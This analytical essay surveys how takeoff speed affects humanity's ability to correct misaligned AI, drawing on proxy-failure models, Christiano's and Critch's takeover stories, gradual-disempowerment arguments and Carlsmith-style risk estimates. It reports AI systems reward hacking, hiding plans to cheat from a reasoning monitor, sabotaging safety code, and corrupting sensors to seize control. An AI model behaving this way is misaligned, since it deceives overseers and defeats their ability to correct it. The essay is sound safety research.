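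In the content example, the sensitivity of each attribute is 1/(2*s*<sub>*i*</sub>). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers have picked the right proxy. All four sensitivities are equal when each attribute reaches 5, and after that diversity and well-being are the more sensitive pair. Suppose revenue and engagement each rise by half a point a month. The proxy is then right for eight months. Designers who review it every two months can stop at the best point. Designers who review it every six months find at the first review that the proxy is still right, and at the second that they have lost everything they gained. If the system works twice as fast, they have lost those gains by the first six-month review.

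Whether correction fails therefore depends on the speed of change multiplied by the time between reviews, much like the growth in capability per correction cycle. Correction can fail without any jump, but a slower system or more frequent reviews would prevent this kind of failure.

In the example, designers who review too late can still recover by switching to a proxy that covers diversity and well-being, which the system will then restore. This works only if they can still change the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that the system must not hinder them. The designers must also be able to see what has happened, and the model assumes that people observe the true state of the world at every review. If they can't observe well-being, they will see only that the proxy is rising, even if they review it every week.

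Another remedy is to require the system to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the model, combining this with regular updates leads to the best possible state. But the requirement is hard to implement when there are many omitted attributes and nobody has managed to specify them.

### A society that keeps improving its measures

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes people who update their proxies often and sensibly but still lose control because they can no longer see what is happening. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the goal people train a system on is the one they want. In the story, the systems do learn their training goal, which is roughly to make the world look good to people who check carefully.

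AI systems run factories, invest money and design weapons. People can't understand the designs, so they judge them by results. Some early failures are obvious. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy capture a city because they have learned that losing it is acceptable if false messages from the city report that everything is fine.

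People fix all of these. They penalise advisers for fraud that emerges later, correct the audited figures and watch the city by satellite. If one camera might be compromised, they add a hundred others. The systems learn to avoid anything that would look bad in next year's records. When drones begin to threaten people, new rules make attacks traceable to whoever is responsible. Hardly anyone understands how the rules work, but people can tell that they are safe.

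People also train AI watchdogs to warn them. At first the watchdogs explain real dangers and people act on the warnings, but later people can't tell real warnings from invented ones. Some auditors always report that there is no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. Eventually the systems take over the sensors and the data centres, leaving no trace in any report, and stop anyone who tries to intervene.

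A reader asked why none of the security systems would expose the plan, since people would presumably reward a system that did. Christiano replied that the story only works if the plan doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out all its catches. If people could understand the danger once it was explained, they would train systems to explain it. The story therefore assumes that people can't understand important actions even with AI's help, which is a stronger assumption than that people choose bad proxies.

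The story also depends on change happening quickly. People can design better sensors only by thinking of new ones or recognising a real warning, and by the end this is hopelessly slow compared with the automated economy. The story takes about three years to go from a somewhat strange world to explosive change. Christiano guessed that the real figure would be between three and thirty years. He thought the story would be much scarier with a much faster takeoff and significantly less scary with a much slower one, mostly because people would have time to solve the problem. He did not offer the story as his main forecast. In it, he made the alignment problem harder than he expected, but he also made society more competent.

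### Evidence from AI models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall of true value in real AI training. They studied reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. Developers can then train a chatbot on those predictions. Having people judge every answer would have been expensive, so the researchers used one large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its ratings, optimised a language model against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

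The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One method they tested was to generate many answers and keep the one the proxy rated highest. For this method the gold score closely followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the language model's answers from where they began, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger proxy models, and more data to train them on, gave better results. Better proxies therefore allowed more optimisation before harm set in. The gold model was itself only an imitation of human judgement, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be with real people.

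More recent systems exploit proxies in ways that are easier to recognise as cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model did this in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7 per cent of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In the first set, the scoring code was often visible to the model. A year later, the same kind of cheating spoiled METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

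Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, tried to correct such behaviour while training a reasoning model to write code. The model had found ways to pass tests without solving the problems. A second model that read the first model's written reasoning caught 95 per cent of these cheats, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalised the first model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, which turned their best source of information into another target, as the imagined city did with its survey. With enough of this training, the model stopped mentioning its plans to cheat but often still cheated.

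Reward hacking can also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which largely stopped the cheating from leading to worse behaviour.

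These experiments support Christiano's claim that a repair can raise the measured score without fixing the fault. They give less support to the idea that people will lose the ability to tell when this has happened. In each case the researchers had a check that the model hadn't been trained to satisfy, whether a gold model, a transcript of its reasoning or a different kind of task. Most of the cheating was also in coding tasks, where an expert can read the program and see what went wrong.

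### Could every institution miss the same fault?

Societies have more than one way to correct a bad measure. Customers can abandon a company, courts can punish fraud and voters can remove a government. Los Angeles reduced its oversight of police officers in late 2002, and by 2006 the fall in the arrest ratio had entirely reversed. The bad incentives did a lot of harm for several years, but the city was still able to change them.

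Markets, courts and voters would fail together only if they depended on the same misleading information. A customer can tell whether a washing machine works by using it, but has to rely on reports to judge a pension fund. A court needs someone who knows they have been harmed, and evidence that a judge can follow. Voters know whether they have been robbed, but depend on others to tell them whether the army would obey its orders. Failure is therefore more likely in finance or defence than in household goods, and AI would have to corrupt many separate sources of information to affect them all.

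The harm would also have to stay outside people's daily experience. Christiano imagines people becoming richer for a while, while educated people disagree about whether things are going well. If AI made people hungry or ill, they would notice, whatever the official figures showed. But a system trained on detailed measures would avoid many of these obvious harms and could still become very powerful.

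Even people who noticed the problem might hesitate to act, because a country that restricted AI could fall behind its rivals, just as a cautious developer can. Companies and their automated lobbyists would resist restrictions that reduced their profits. Grace's comparison with corporations is relevant because people have kept some control over corporations despite strong lobbying. Christiano accepts that the two situations would look similar in the short term, but he thinks they would diverge as human reasoning became weaker compared with what AI could achieve by trial and error.

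One commenter on Christiano's essay expected people to use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning too, which would make the first part of the problem likely to solve itself. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If an AI system gives honest help with even a few important questions, people can use it to check the other systems. But if people have trained all their systems on similar proxies, several may agree on a wrong answer.

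### A worse world or a lost one

Optimising bad measures might leave people with misleading news, useless products and poor government. AI would not have overpowered them, and they could still change course. The loss would be permanent only if people also became unable to replace the measures or the systems that pursue them. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the recoverable case corresponds to a late update and the permanent case to no further updates.

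In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that the middle ground is unstable. People will either use fairly well aligned AI to improve alignment and reverse most of the damage, or lose the power to do that and then lose nearly all control of the future. He also objected that the essay could mislead readers into imagining a takeover without force, even though the AI systems would end up controlling the world's armies.

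Christiano agreed that AI would control military force soon after people had lost the ability to steer society. He concentrated on the earlier period because people could still act then. But he thought this period might last only about a year, since he expected AI to become dangerous shortly before an explosive acceleration in progress. His account of proxy failure therefore needs no discontinuity, but it doesn't assume that people would have decades to correct the problem. If the acceleration came much later, people would have longer to find independent ways of checking what their systems were doing. If it came very quickly, Christiano thought much the same failure could occur inside a single laboratory, before markets, courts or voters could respond.

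## How can gradual delegation remove the ability to correct?

In Christiano's account, people lose control because they train AI on measures that diverge from what they want. But even a system that does exactly what its manager wants could do the work of everyone the manager employs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many decisions to hand work to AI, each sensible for whoever makes it, could leave people permanently unable to steer the economy, culture or the state. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone, so people could lose control of the future even if Carlsmith's premise that deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways is false.

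### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people may matter more. A company needs workers and customers, an army needs soldiers, and a government needs taxpayers and officials, so all of them have some reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. If AI can do the work, that reason weakens. The deliberate acts weaken too, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer that doesn't need the workers.

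In the United States, labour has received around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Most people can reliably buy things like coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. Companies that keep humans closely involved in decisions would fall behind those that don't, much as developers who accept an alignment tax fall behind those who refuse it. Workers would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make replacing them even more attractive.

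The early stages could feel like success. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. People might still live well on dividends or state payments. Suppose they now direct 70 of the economy's 100 units of spending. If the economy grows tenfold and they direct 140 of the 1,000 units, they are twice as rich, but their share of the decisions about what to produce has fallen from 70 per cent to 14. In a worse case, automated companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

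Kulveit and colleagues compare cultural ideas to organisms that spread from host to host. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community, which has limited how harmful beliefs can become. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such a belief going without healthy human hosts. Sydney, the hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, is a small early example. Developers trained later models on text that included stories about Sydney, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. This has done little harm, but societies took years to learn to resist spam and online propaganda, and AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them.

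Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable to their citizens than those funded by taxes, and the same might be true of a government funded by the profits of AI companies. Automated forces might not refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers can, which would remove a limit on what a ruler dares to order. AI surveillance could also let a government stop protests before they begin. Elections might continue, but if ministers relied on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws, voters could replace the ministers without changing much of what the state did.

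The comparison with oil states only partly supports the argument. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Institutions can therefore outlast the needs that helped to create them. But even oil states need human officials and police, so it is harder to say how long institutions would last if the state needed almost nothing from almost anyone.

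### Why one institution may not rescue another

If the economy stopped serving people, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes, so a hostile government could harm them more and they would be less able to stop it. Similarly, a government that protected its citizens from AI propaganda would gain the power to decide what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would make it more vulnerable to anyone who could manipulate them.

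Companies and governments can also use influence in one area to gain it in another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape public opinion and the law. Automated companies could do the same to defeat limits on automation, and each success would bring more money for the next campaign. Nobody has to plan the overall result, because each group has its own motives: companies want profits, governments want to keep up with their rivals, and some people want an AI partner without the stigma.

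This argument shows that rescue by another institution has side effects, but not that they outweigh the benefits. People with a guaranteed income might have more time to organise and less fear of losing their jobs if they spoke out. Much would depend on whether they won legal protection for the income while the government still needed their votes and work.

### Collapse after many small harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, in which a superintelligent system abruptly overwhelms humanity, with "accumulative" ones, in which many moderate harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Institutions break down in her accumulative scenario, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account they may keep running efficiently without serving people.

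Her main scenario is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals can get into essential networks through household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust their governments or one another can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

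Harms that society could survive separately might be fatal together. Suppose a society has 100 units of capacity to cope with emergencies, and that manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of rights each remove a tenth of whatever capacity remains. Any one of them would leave 90 units, and all five would leave about 59. Society could then survive an emergency that takes 70 units to manage after any single harm, but not after all five. An official who examined each harm separately could correctly report that none of them threatened civilisation by itself.

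Correction fails here because the harms damage the courts, free press and public trust that people would use to fix the next problem. Kasirzadeh therefore wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse might reach everywhere, but not why it would be permanent, and most countries recovered from the pandemic's disruption within a few years. She also writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the trigger in her scenario, simultaneous attacks on the grids of three continents, would be a disaster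 even for a healthy one.

A collapse also differs from AI overpowering humanity. If the automated systems failed along with everything else, nobody would be in control, and the survivors might eventually rebuild.

### Companies that nobody can stop

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), an essay by AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how competition could keep automation going even if most people wanted to stop it. In the essay's scenario, companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job. Those that automate more make deals faster, so the others have to follow. Eventually mining, construction and manufacturing companies form a "production web" that can run without human workers or customers. It supplies people with plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that it has harmed anyone. By the time people are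 sure that it is working against them, they can't shut it down, and it slowly uses up the farmland, water and oxygen they need.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, AI replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies, and the stricter countries loosen theirs. Some people ask their governments to shut down the web of companies, but the governments find that this would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

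The outcome is the same each time because it doesn't depend on any particular company. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member to stay behind. Similarly, if one company's AI were shut down or retrained, its competitors would take its place. To stop the process, people would have to reduce the competitive pressure, for instance through rules that bind every company.

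It is less clear why well-aligned AI managers would let this happen. A company's AI could warn the directors that they were losing control, and set aside enough resources for its human owners. One answer is that the directors might ask it not to. At first, they might meet their AI chief executive every week to check that they approve of its decisions. If a rival won contracts by letting its own AI act without such meetings, the directors might cut theirs to one a month, then one a year. They would choose each change themselves, even though they would prefer that no company had to make it.

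Competition may also harm human owners less than the story assumes. Suppose AI-run companies reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while a small group of human owners reinvests 95 per cent and lives on the rest. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the companies' wealth has grown 10,000 times, the owners' wealth has grown about 6,900 times, so it has fallen by only about a third relative to the companies'. The danger is greater if companies can take the owners' property or change the laws that protect it. A reader who recommends Critch's essay also criticises its assumption that companies always adopt the most efficient method, since large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may turn against automation.

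### Skill, leverage and the cost of going back

Delegation can stop people from correcting a problem in three ways. They may lose the skill to judge whether AI is doing a job well, as when a doctor can no longer read a scan. They may keep the skill but lose the influence to make anyone listen, as when the hospital ignores the doctor. Or they may keep both but find it too difficult to go back. If the hospital has closed its training programme and sold its old equipment, even a director who agrees with the doctor may be unable to stop using AI.

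The best-known evidence on skill is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

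The researchers didn't assign patients or doctors at random, so something else, such as a change in workload or in the mix of patients, may have caused the decline. If AI caused it, the result is worrying because doctors were supposed to check the AI's work. But the study covers one task over a few months, and doctors might regain the skill with practice. Other doctors who had never used AI could still do the examination, and the researchers could still measure the decline. A civilisation would have lost the skill to judge only if nobody still had it and nobody could tell that it was gone.

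People can also hand over judgement in their private lives. For the 2026 paper *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and two researchers who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs or with value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their own values. The potential for false beliefs was severe in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and for users acting against their own values in one in 6,000. Some users asked Claude to write personal messages and apparently sent them word for word.

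These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 a day with severe potential for creating false beliefs. Users also rated such conversations more highly, so a company that trained its chatbot to please users could make the problem worse. The study measured potential, though, and mostly had no data on what users believed or did afterwards. It also didn't compare Claude with the friends, websites and horoscopes that people might have consulted instead. Nothing in it suggests that users in general had lost the ability to disagree with a chatbot.

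Leverage is harder to measure. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little involvement afterwards rose from 27 per cent around the start of 2025 to 39 per cent in August. Businesses that built Claude into their software automated tasks in 77 per cent of cases. But the trend was not steady. In November 2025, chatbot users worked with Claude in 52 per cent of conversations and automated the task in 45 per cent.

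The share of conversations in which people delegate tasks doesn't measure how much of all work they delegate, and people who delegate a task may become more valuable to their employers because they get more done. Even at Anthropic, where METR found strong signs of AI accelerating research, people still directed the work in October 2026. People's leverage depends on whether an employer or a government could manage without them, so a fall in wages as a share of national income would be better evidence of lost leverage than frequent use of chatbots. The labour share data that Kulveit and colleagues report show no such fall over the past century.

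Workers can still use strikes as leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) mentions the Writers Guild of America, whose members went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The strike worked because studios needed writers. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, the same strike might save studios the money they spend on writers.

None of these studies measures how hard it is to go back. The Polish doctors could do a colonoscopy without AI the same day, and OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours. Reversing a choice gets harder as other things come to depend on it. Jedlička's example is the width of railway tracks. Once companies had laid thousands of miles of line and built trains to fit, changing to another width was very expensive, and in the United States it took the Union's victory in the Civil War to speed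 up the adoption of a common width. The example also shows that countries do sometimes make such changes despite the expense. An economy in which AI ran food distribution, hospitals and power stations would be much harder to change than a railway, particularly because people would still need food during the conversion.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's account include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, people seem to watch as they lose their jobs and influence, whereas in the past people have organised, fought back and sometimes changed course. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. He expects AI to create opposing political groups, with people who depend on the AI industry on one side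 and people it has harmed on the other.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would happen everywhere at once. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers more strongly, while China's Communist Party tightly controls companies. If one region went badly wrong, others could see the results. Fear of powerful AI might even cause an upheaval before such AI existed, which he calls a "social singularity". Predicting that people will lose control could then lead them to act and prevent it.

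Both accounts consider forces that could slow the process, so the charge that they have only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh draws her path to catastrophe as a zigzag, to allow for partial recoveries, and asks how to tell when balancing forces can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer that the economic pressure to replace people would also push politics and culture to allow it, and they propose taxes, laws and international agreements to resist it. But Jedlička is right that resistance has little effect on the course of either story. Neither account works out what would happen if, say, a major country elected a government that promised to ban AI from most jobs.

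Resistance doesn't necessarily lead to correction. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the machines spread anyway. Conflict between countries could even speed up delegation, because each army would fear that its enemy's automated weapons would react faster. The timing of resistance matters most. A general strike could stop an economy early on but might do very little once AI had replaced most workers. An automated police force could make later protest even harder.

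Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, apparently from nowhere. That possibility would be much less hopeful if people had already lost their leverage by then. He also warns against relying too much on past recoveries, because only the societies that recovered are left to draw lessons, and because no earlier society faced machines more intelligent than its members.

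In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for optimism. They expect AI to spread over decades, partly because organisations adopt it cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect more human jobs to consist of setting its goals, monitoring it and limiting what it can do. They think companies will want this control because poorly supervised AI makes too many expensive mistakes, and regulators can add to the incentive.

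This is a good reply to the idea that companies will hand everything over as soon as a machine can do the work, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues' main worry. An automated company could make very few mistakes, from its owners' point of view, and still leave most people without an income or any say in what it did. Human supervisors could also keep their job titles after losing the ability to supervise. In the Polish study, the doctors who missed more adenomas were the ones responsible for checking the AI's work.

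Slow adoption gives people longer to notice such problems and fix them. A clinic could ask doctors to do a tenth of examinations without AI and measure how they perform. Airlines already make pilots practise emergencies in simulators because autopilots do so much of the ordinary flying. These remedies take time and money, so competition would push companies to cut back on them, but rules for pilots bind every airline in a country and have lasted for decades.

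### Aligned advisers

If everyone had a completely loyal AI adviser that was cleverer than any human, people might see the danger in time and know what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. But one of these researchers, commenting on Zvi's essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, wrote that even fully aligned representatives wouldn't necessarily solve problems that require everyone to act together. He wasn't certain, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter at the same time.

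Suppose two countries must each decide whether to keep people in charge of their armies. If both do, each scores 3. If both hand command to AI, each scores 2. If only one hands over command, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each country therefore scores one point more by handing over command, whatever the other does. A loyal adviser that took the other side's choice as given would recommend handing over command, and both countries would end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

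AI advisers could help by changing the payoffs. If they designed inspections that caught any cheating, and a penalty of two points for whoever cheated, keeping people in command would be the better choice for both countries. They might find such agreements where human diplomats had failed. They might also find new ways to cheat, or commit their countries in advance to threats that left no room for a deal. In the original example, the weaker side in an arms race rejects a complicated agreement because it fears that the agreement would eventually disempower it anyway.

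Loyal advisers would still be valuable for problems that don't need everyone's agreement. They could tell a voter what a new law would do, or warn doctors that their skills were slipping. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes, suggests that people could deal with many of the problems as they emerged. The notes put some of the paper's scenarios at about a tenth as likely as a small group seizing power or AI systems being misaligned. They also suggest that handing control to aligned AI could turn out well. This is plausible if the AI keeps doing what people want and they can reverse the decision, but much less reassuring if they can't. With a reversible decision, they would have delegated the work without giving up control.

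Legal ownership might protect people even without good advice. Rob Wiblin asked Duvenaud in an interview why people should worry if humans own all the AI systems and receive all the profits. Duvenaud thought setting up such protections was a great idea. But ownership has not always preserved power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and political connections and lost ground to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats mostly remained comfortable, which suggests that owners might lose influence long before they lost their homes. People who owned nothing when AI replaced their work would have less protection, unless the state gave them a share.

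### Does the argument need slow progress?

Kulveit and colleagues assume gradual progress to show that disempowerment doesn't require a sudden leap in capability. Critch goes further and argues that the process he describes can happen at any speed. In his fastest version, a company releases software for automated bargaining, and within 150 days the organisations that run on it have deals with almost every major company. Early in the second year, these organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories. People have less time to see what is happening than in his slower versions, but competition drives the process in the same way.

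Speed affects the three losses differently. Skills take time to disappear. If a profession stopped training newcomers and careers lasted forty years, about a quarter of its members would have retired after ten years, but only one in forty after a single year. After a one-year takeoff, many people would therefore still know how to do the work, though they might not understand the systems that had replaced them. People could lose their leverage as soon as AI became good and cheap enough to replace them, even if few employers had done so, because the threat of replacement would weaken a strike. The cost of going back usually builds up over years, as companies close old facilities and build new ones around AI.

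A long transition therefore gives people more time both to protect their position and to forget how to manage without AI. Which effect is larger depends on what they do early on, while they still have the skills, the leverage and a workable alternative. A country that kept training doctors, wrote income rights into its constitution and tested whether its power stations could run by hand would benefit from every extra year. A country that waited for clear proof of harm might find correction harder each year.

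Faster dangers may arrive before gradual disempowerment. Zvi's essay treats it as a problem that remains in worlds that have survived the others, including the risk of failing to align superintelligence on the first attempt. People in those worlds would have AI that did what they asked, but would still have to agree on what not to ask of it.

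## How does takeoff speed change the probability that AI overpowers humanity?

People could fail to correct misaligned AI in a takeoff of any length, so the question is how much more likely a fast takeoff makes that failure. Because there are no past takeoffs to count, anyone who estimates this has to combine judgements about separate steps and work out which steps depend on speed.

### Carlsmith's estimate

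Carlsmith did the first part of this in 2021, when he gave his six premises the following conditional probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Chance that it and all earlier premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced, planning and strategically aware systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% |
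| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to about 5 per cent and warned against taking it too seriously. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10 per cent, without saying which premises had changed. Even if he had become certain of the first premise, the result would have risen only to about 8 per cent, so he had probably become more pessimistic about at least one of the others.

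Takeoff speed matters most for the fourth and fifth premises, which both depend on whether people correct misaligned AI. Carlsmith gave the fourth a 35 per cent chance of being false, partly because he expected a good number of warning shots first. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought it far from certain that such damage would grow into the loss of all human power, "especially in slower take-off scenarios".

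If both premises were certain, his total would be about 20 per cent. So he expected correction, and limits on what the systems could do or would want, to remove about three-quarters of the danger. He placed a lot of confidence in correction, and a very fast takeoff might undermine much of that confidence.

Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophes that happen by 2070, which makes slow takeoffs look a little safer than they are. If a takeoff began in 2060 and led to catastrophe in 2075, it would not count, but a one-year takeoff that began in 2060 and led to catastrophe would. He says that a later deadline would raise his estimates.

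### Splitting the fifth premise

Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the fifth premise is an average over takeoffs of every speed. It can be split into two parts:

0.40 = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Here *p* is the chance that the takeoff is fast, *a* is the chance that people fail to contain the damage in a fast takeoff, and *b* is the chance that they fail in a gradual one. Carlsmith didn't make this split. The values below are only illustrations, and *p* is 30 per cent in all of them.

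| Failure in a fast takeoff (*a*) | Failure in a gradual takeoff (*b*) | Share of failures that occur in fast takeoffs | Reduction in failures if every takeoff were gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23% | 60% | 43% |
| 50% | 36% | 37.5% | 11% |
| 40% | 40% | 30% | None |

The last two columns differ because some of the failures in fast takeoffs would have happened anyway. In the bottom row, 30 per cent of failures occur in fast takeoffs, but speed causes none of them. The 60 per cent in the top row therefore overstates how much of the danger speed causes. If Carlsmith's other premises stayed the same, making every takeoff gradual would cut his total from 5.1 per cent to 2.9 per cent in the top row and to 4.6 per cent in the middle row. Both changes are small compared with his range of 1 to 40 per cent.

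However, takeoff speed might also change the other premises. The 30 per cent is the chance of a fast takeoff if the fourth premise is true, and speed makes that premise more likely too. Suppose a quarter of all takeoffs are fast, and the trillion-dollar damage occurs in 78 per cent of fast takeoffs but only 61 per cent of gradual ones. Fast takeoffs then make up 30 per cent of the cases that reach the fifth premise. With the values in the top row, people fail at both stages in about 62 per cent of fast takeoffs and 14 per cent of gradual ones. The ratio is about 4.5, compared with 3.5 for the fifth premise alone.

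Much of the disagreement about *b* is about deception. Someone might think that people would nearly always recover from a gradual failure unless many AI systems had successfully hidden their aims for years. Suppose failure has an 80 per cent chance if such deception occurs and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. The deception must then have about an 18 per cent chance of occurring to give the 23 per cent in the top row, and about a 37 per cent chance to give the 36 per cent in the middle row. Two people could therefore agree about everything that happens in a month-long takeoff and still disagree about how much speed matters, because only one of them expects treacherous turns.

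### Danger per month and danger per step

Splitting takeoffs into fast and gradual ignores the difference between six months and two years, or between two years and ten. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models risk as varying continuously with speed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, then checked the output himself.

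The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, λ, is the rate per month at which it happens if it hasn't happened already. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>.

For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 per cent. The probability is below 12 per cent because a catastrophe can happen only once.

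The hazard at any moment is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e<sup>−*S*</sup>.

*F* measures AI capability, from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The state hazard, *h*(*F*), is the danger per month of having AI of that capability in use. A system in use for twice as long has twice as many chances to do something disastrous. The step hazard, *k*(*F*), is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training stronger systems whose properties nobody knows yet. Multiplying it by the speed of progress, d*F*/d*t*, gives a danger per month.

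*S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves both kinds of hazard. The model measures *S* by the protection it actually provides, so a repair that only hides a fault adds nothing, even if its developers record it as progress.

In this model, a slower takeoff helps only by giving people more time to learn about safety. If they learn nothing, slowing down can only increase the risk. AI still advances through the same capability levels, so the total step hazard (the risk from each advance) doesn't change, but people spend longer living with each generation of AI, so the total state hazard (the risk that builds up over time) rises.

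### How much learning makes slowness worthwhile

A simple case shows how these effects compete. Suppose *h* and *k* are the same at every level of capability, the takeoff lasts *T* months at a steady speed of 1/*T*, and safety knowledge grows by σ each month. After *t* months, the hazard is (*h* + *k*/*T*)e<sup>−σ*t*</sup>. Adding this up from the start of the takeoff to the end gives

*H* = (*h* + *k*/*T*)(1 − e<sup>−σ*T*</sup>)/σ.

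If σ is zero, this becomes *hT* + *k*. The table uses invented values of 0.05 for *h* and 0.9 for *k*. The third row uses Gan's value for σ, which means that a month of safety research removes about 8 per cent of all later hazard.

| Monthly growth in safety knowledge (σ) | 6-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 60-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.043 | 65% | 71% | 75% |
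| 0.086 | 61% | 60% | 53% |
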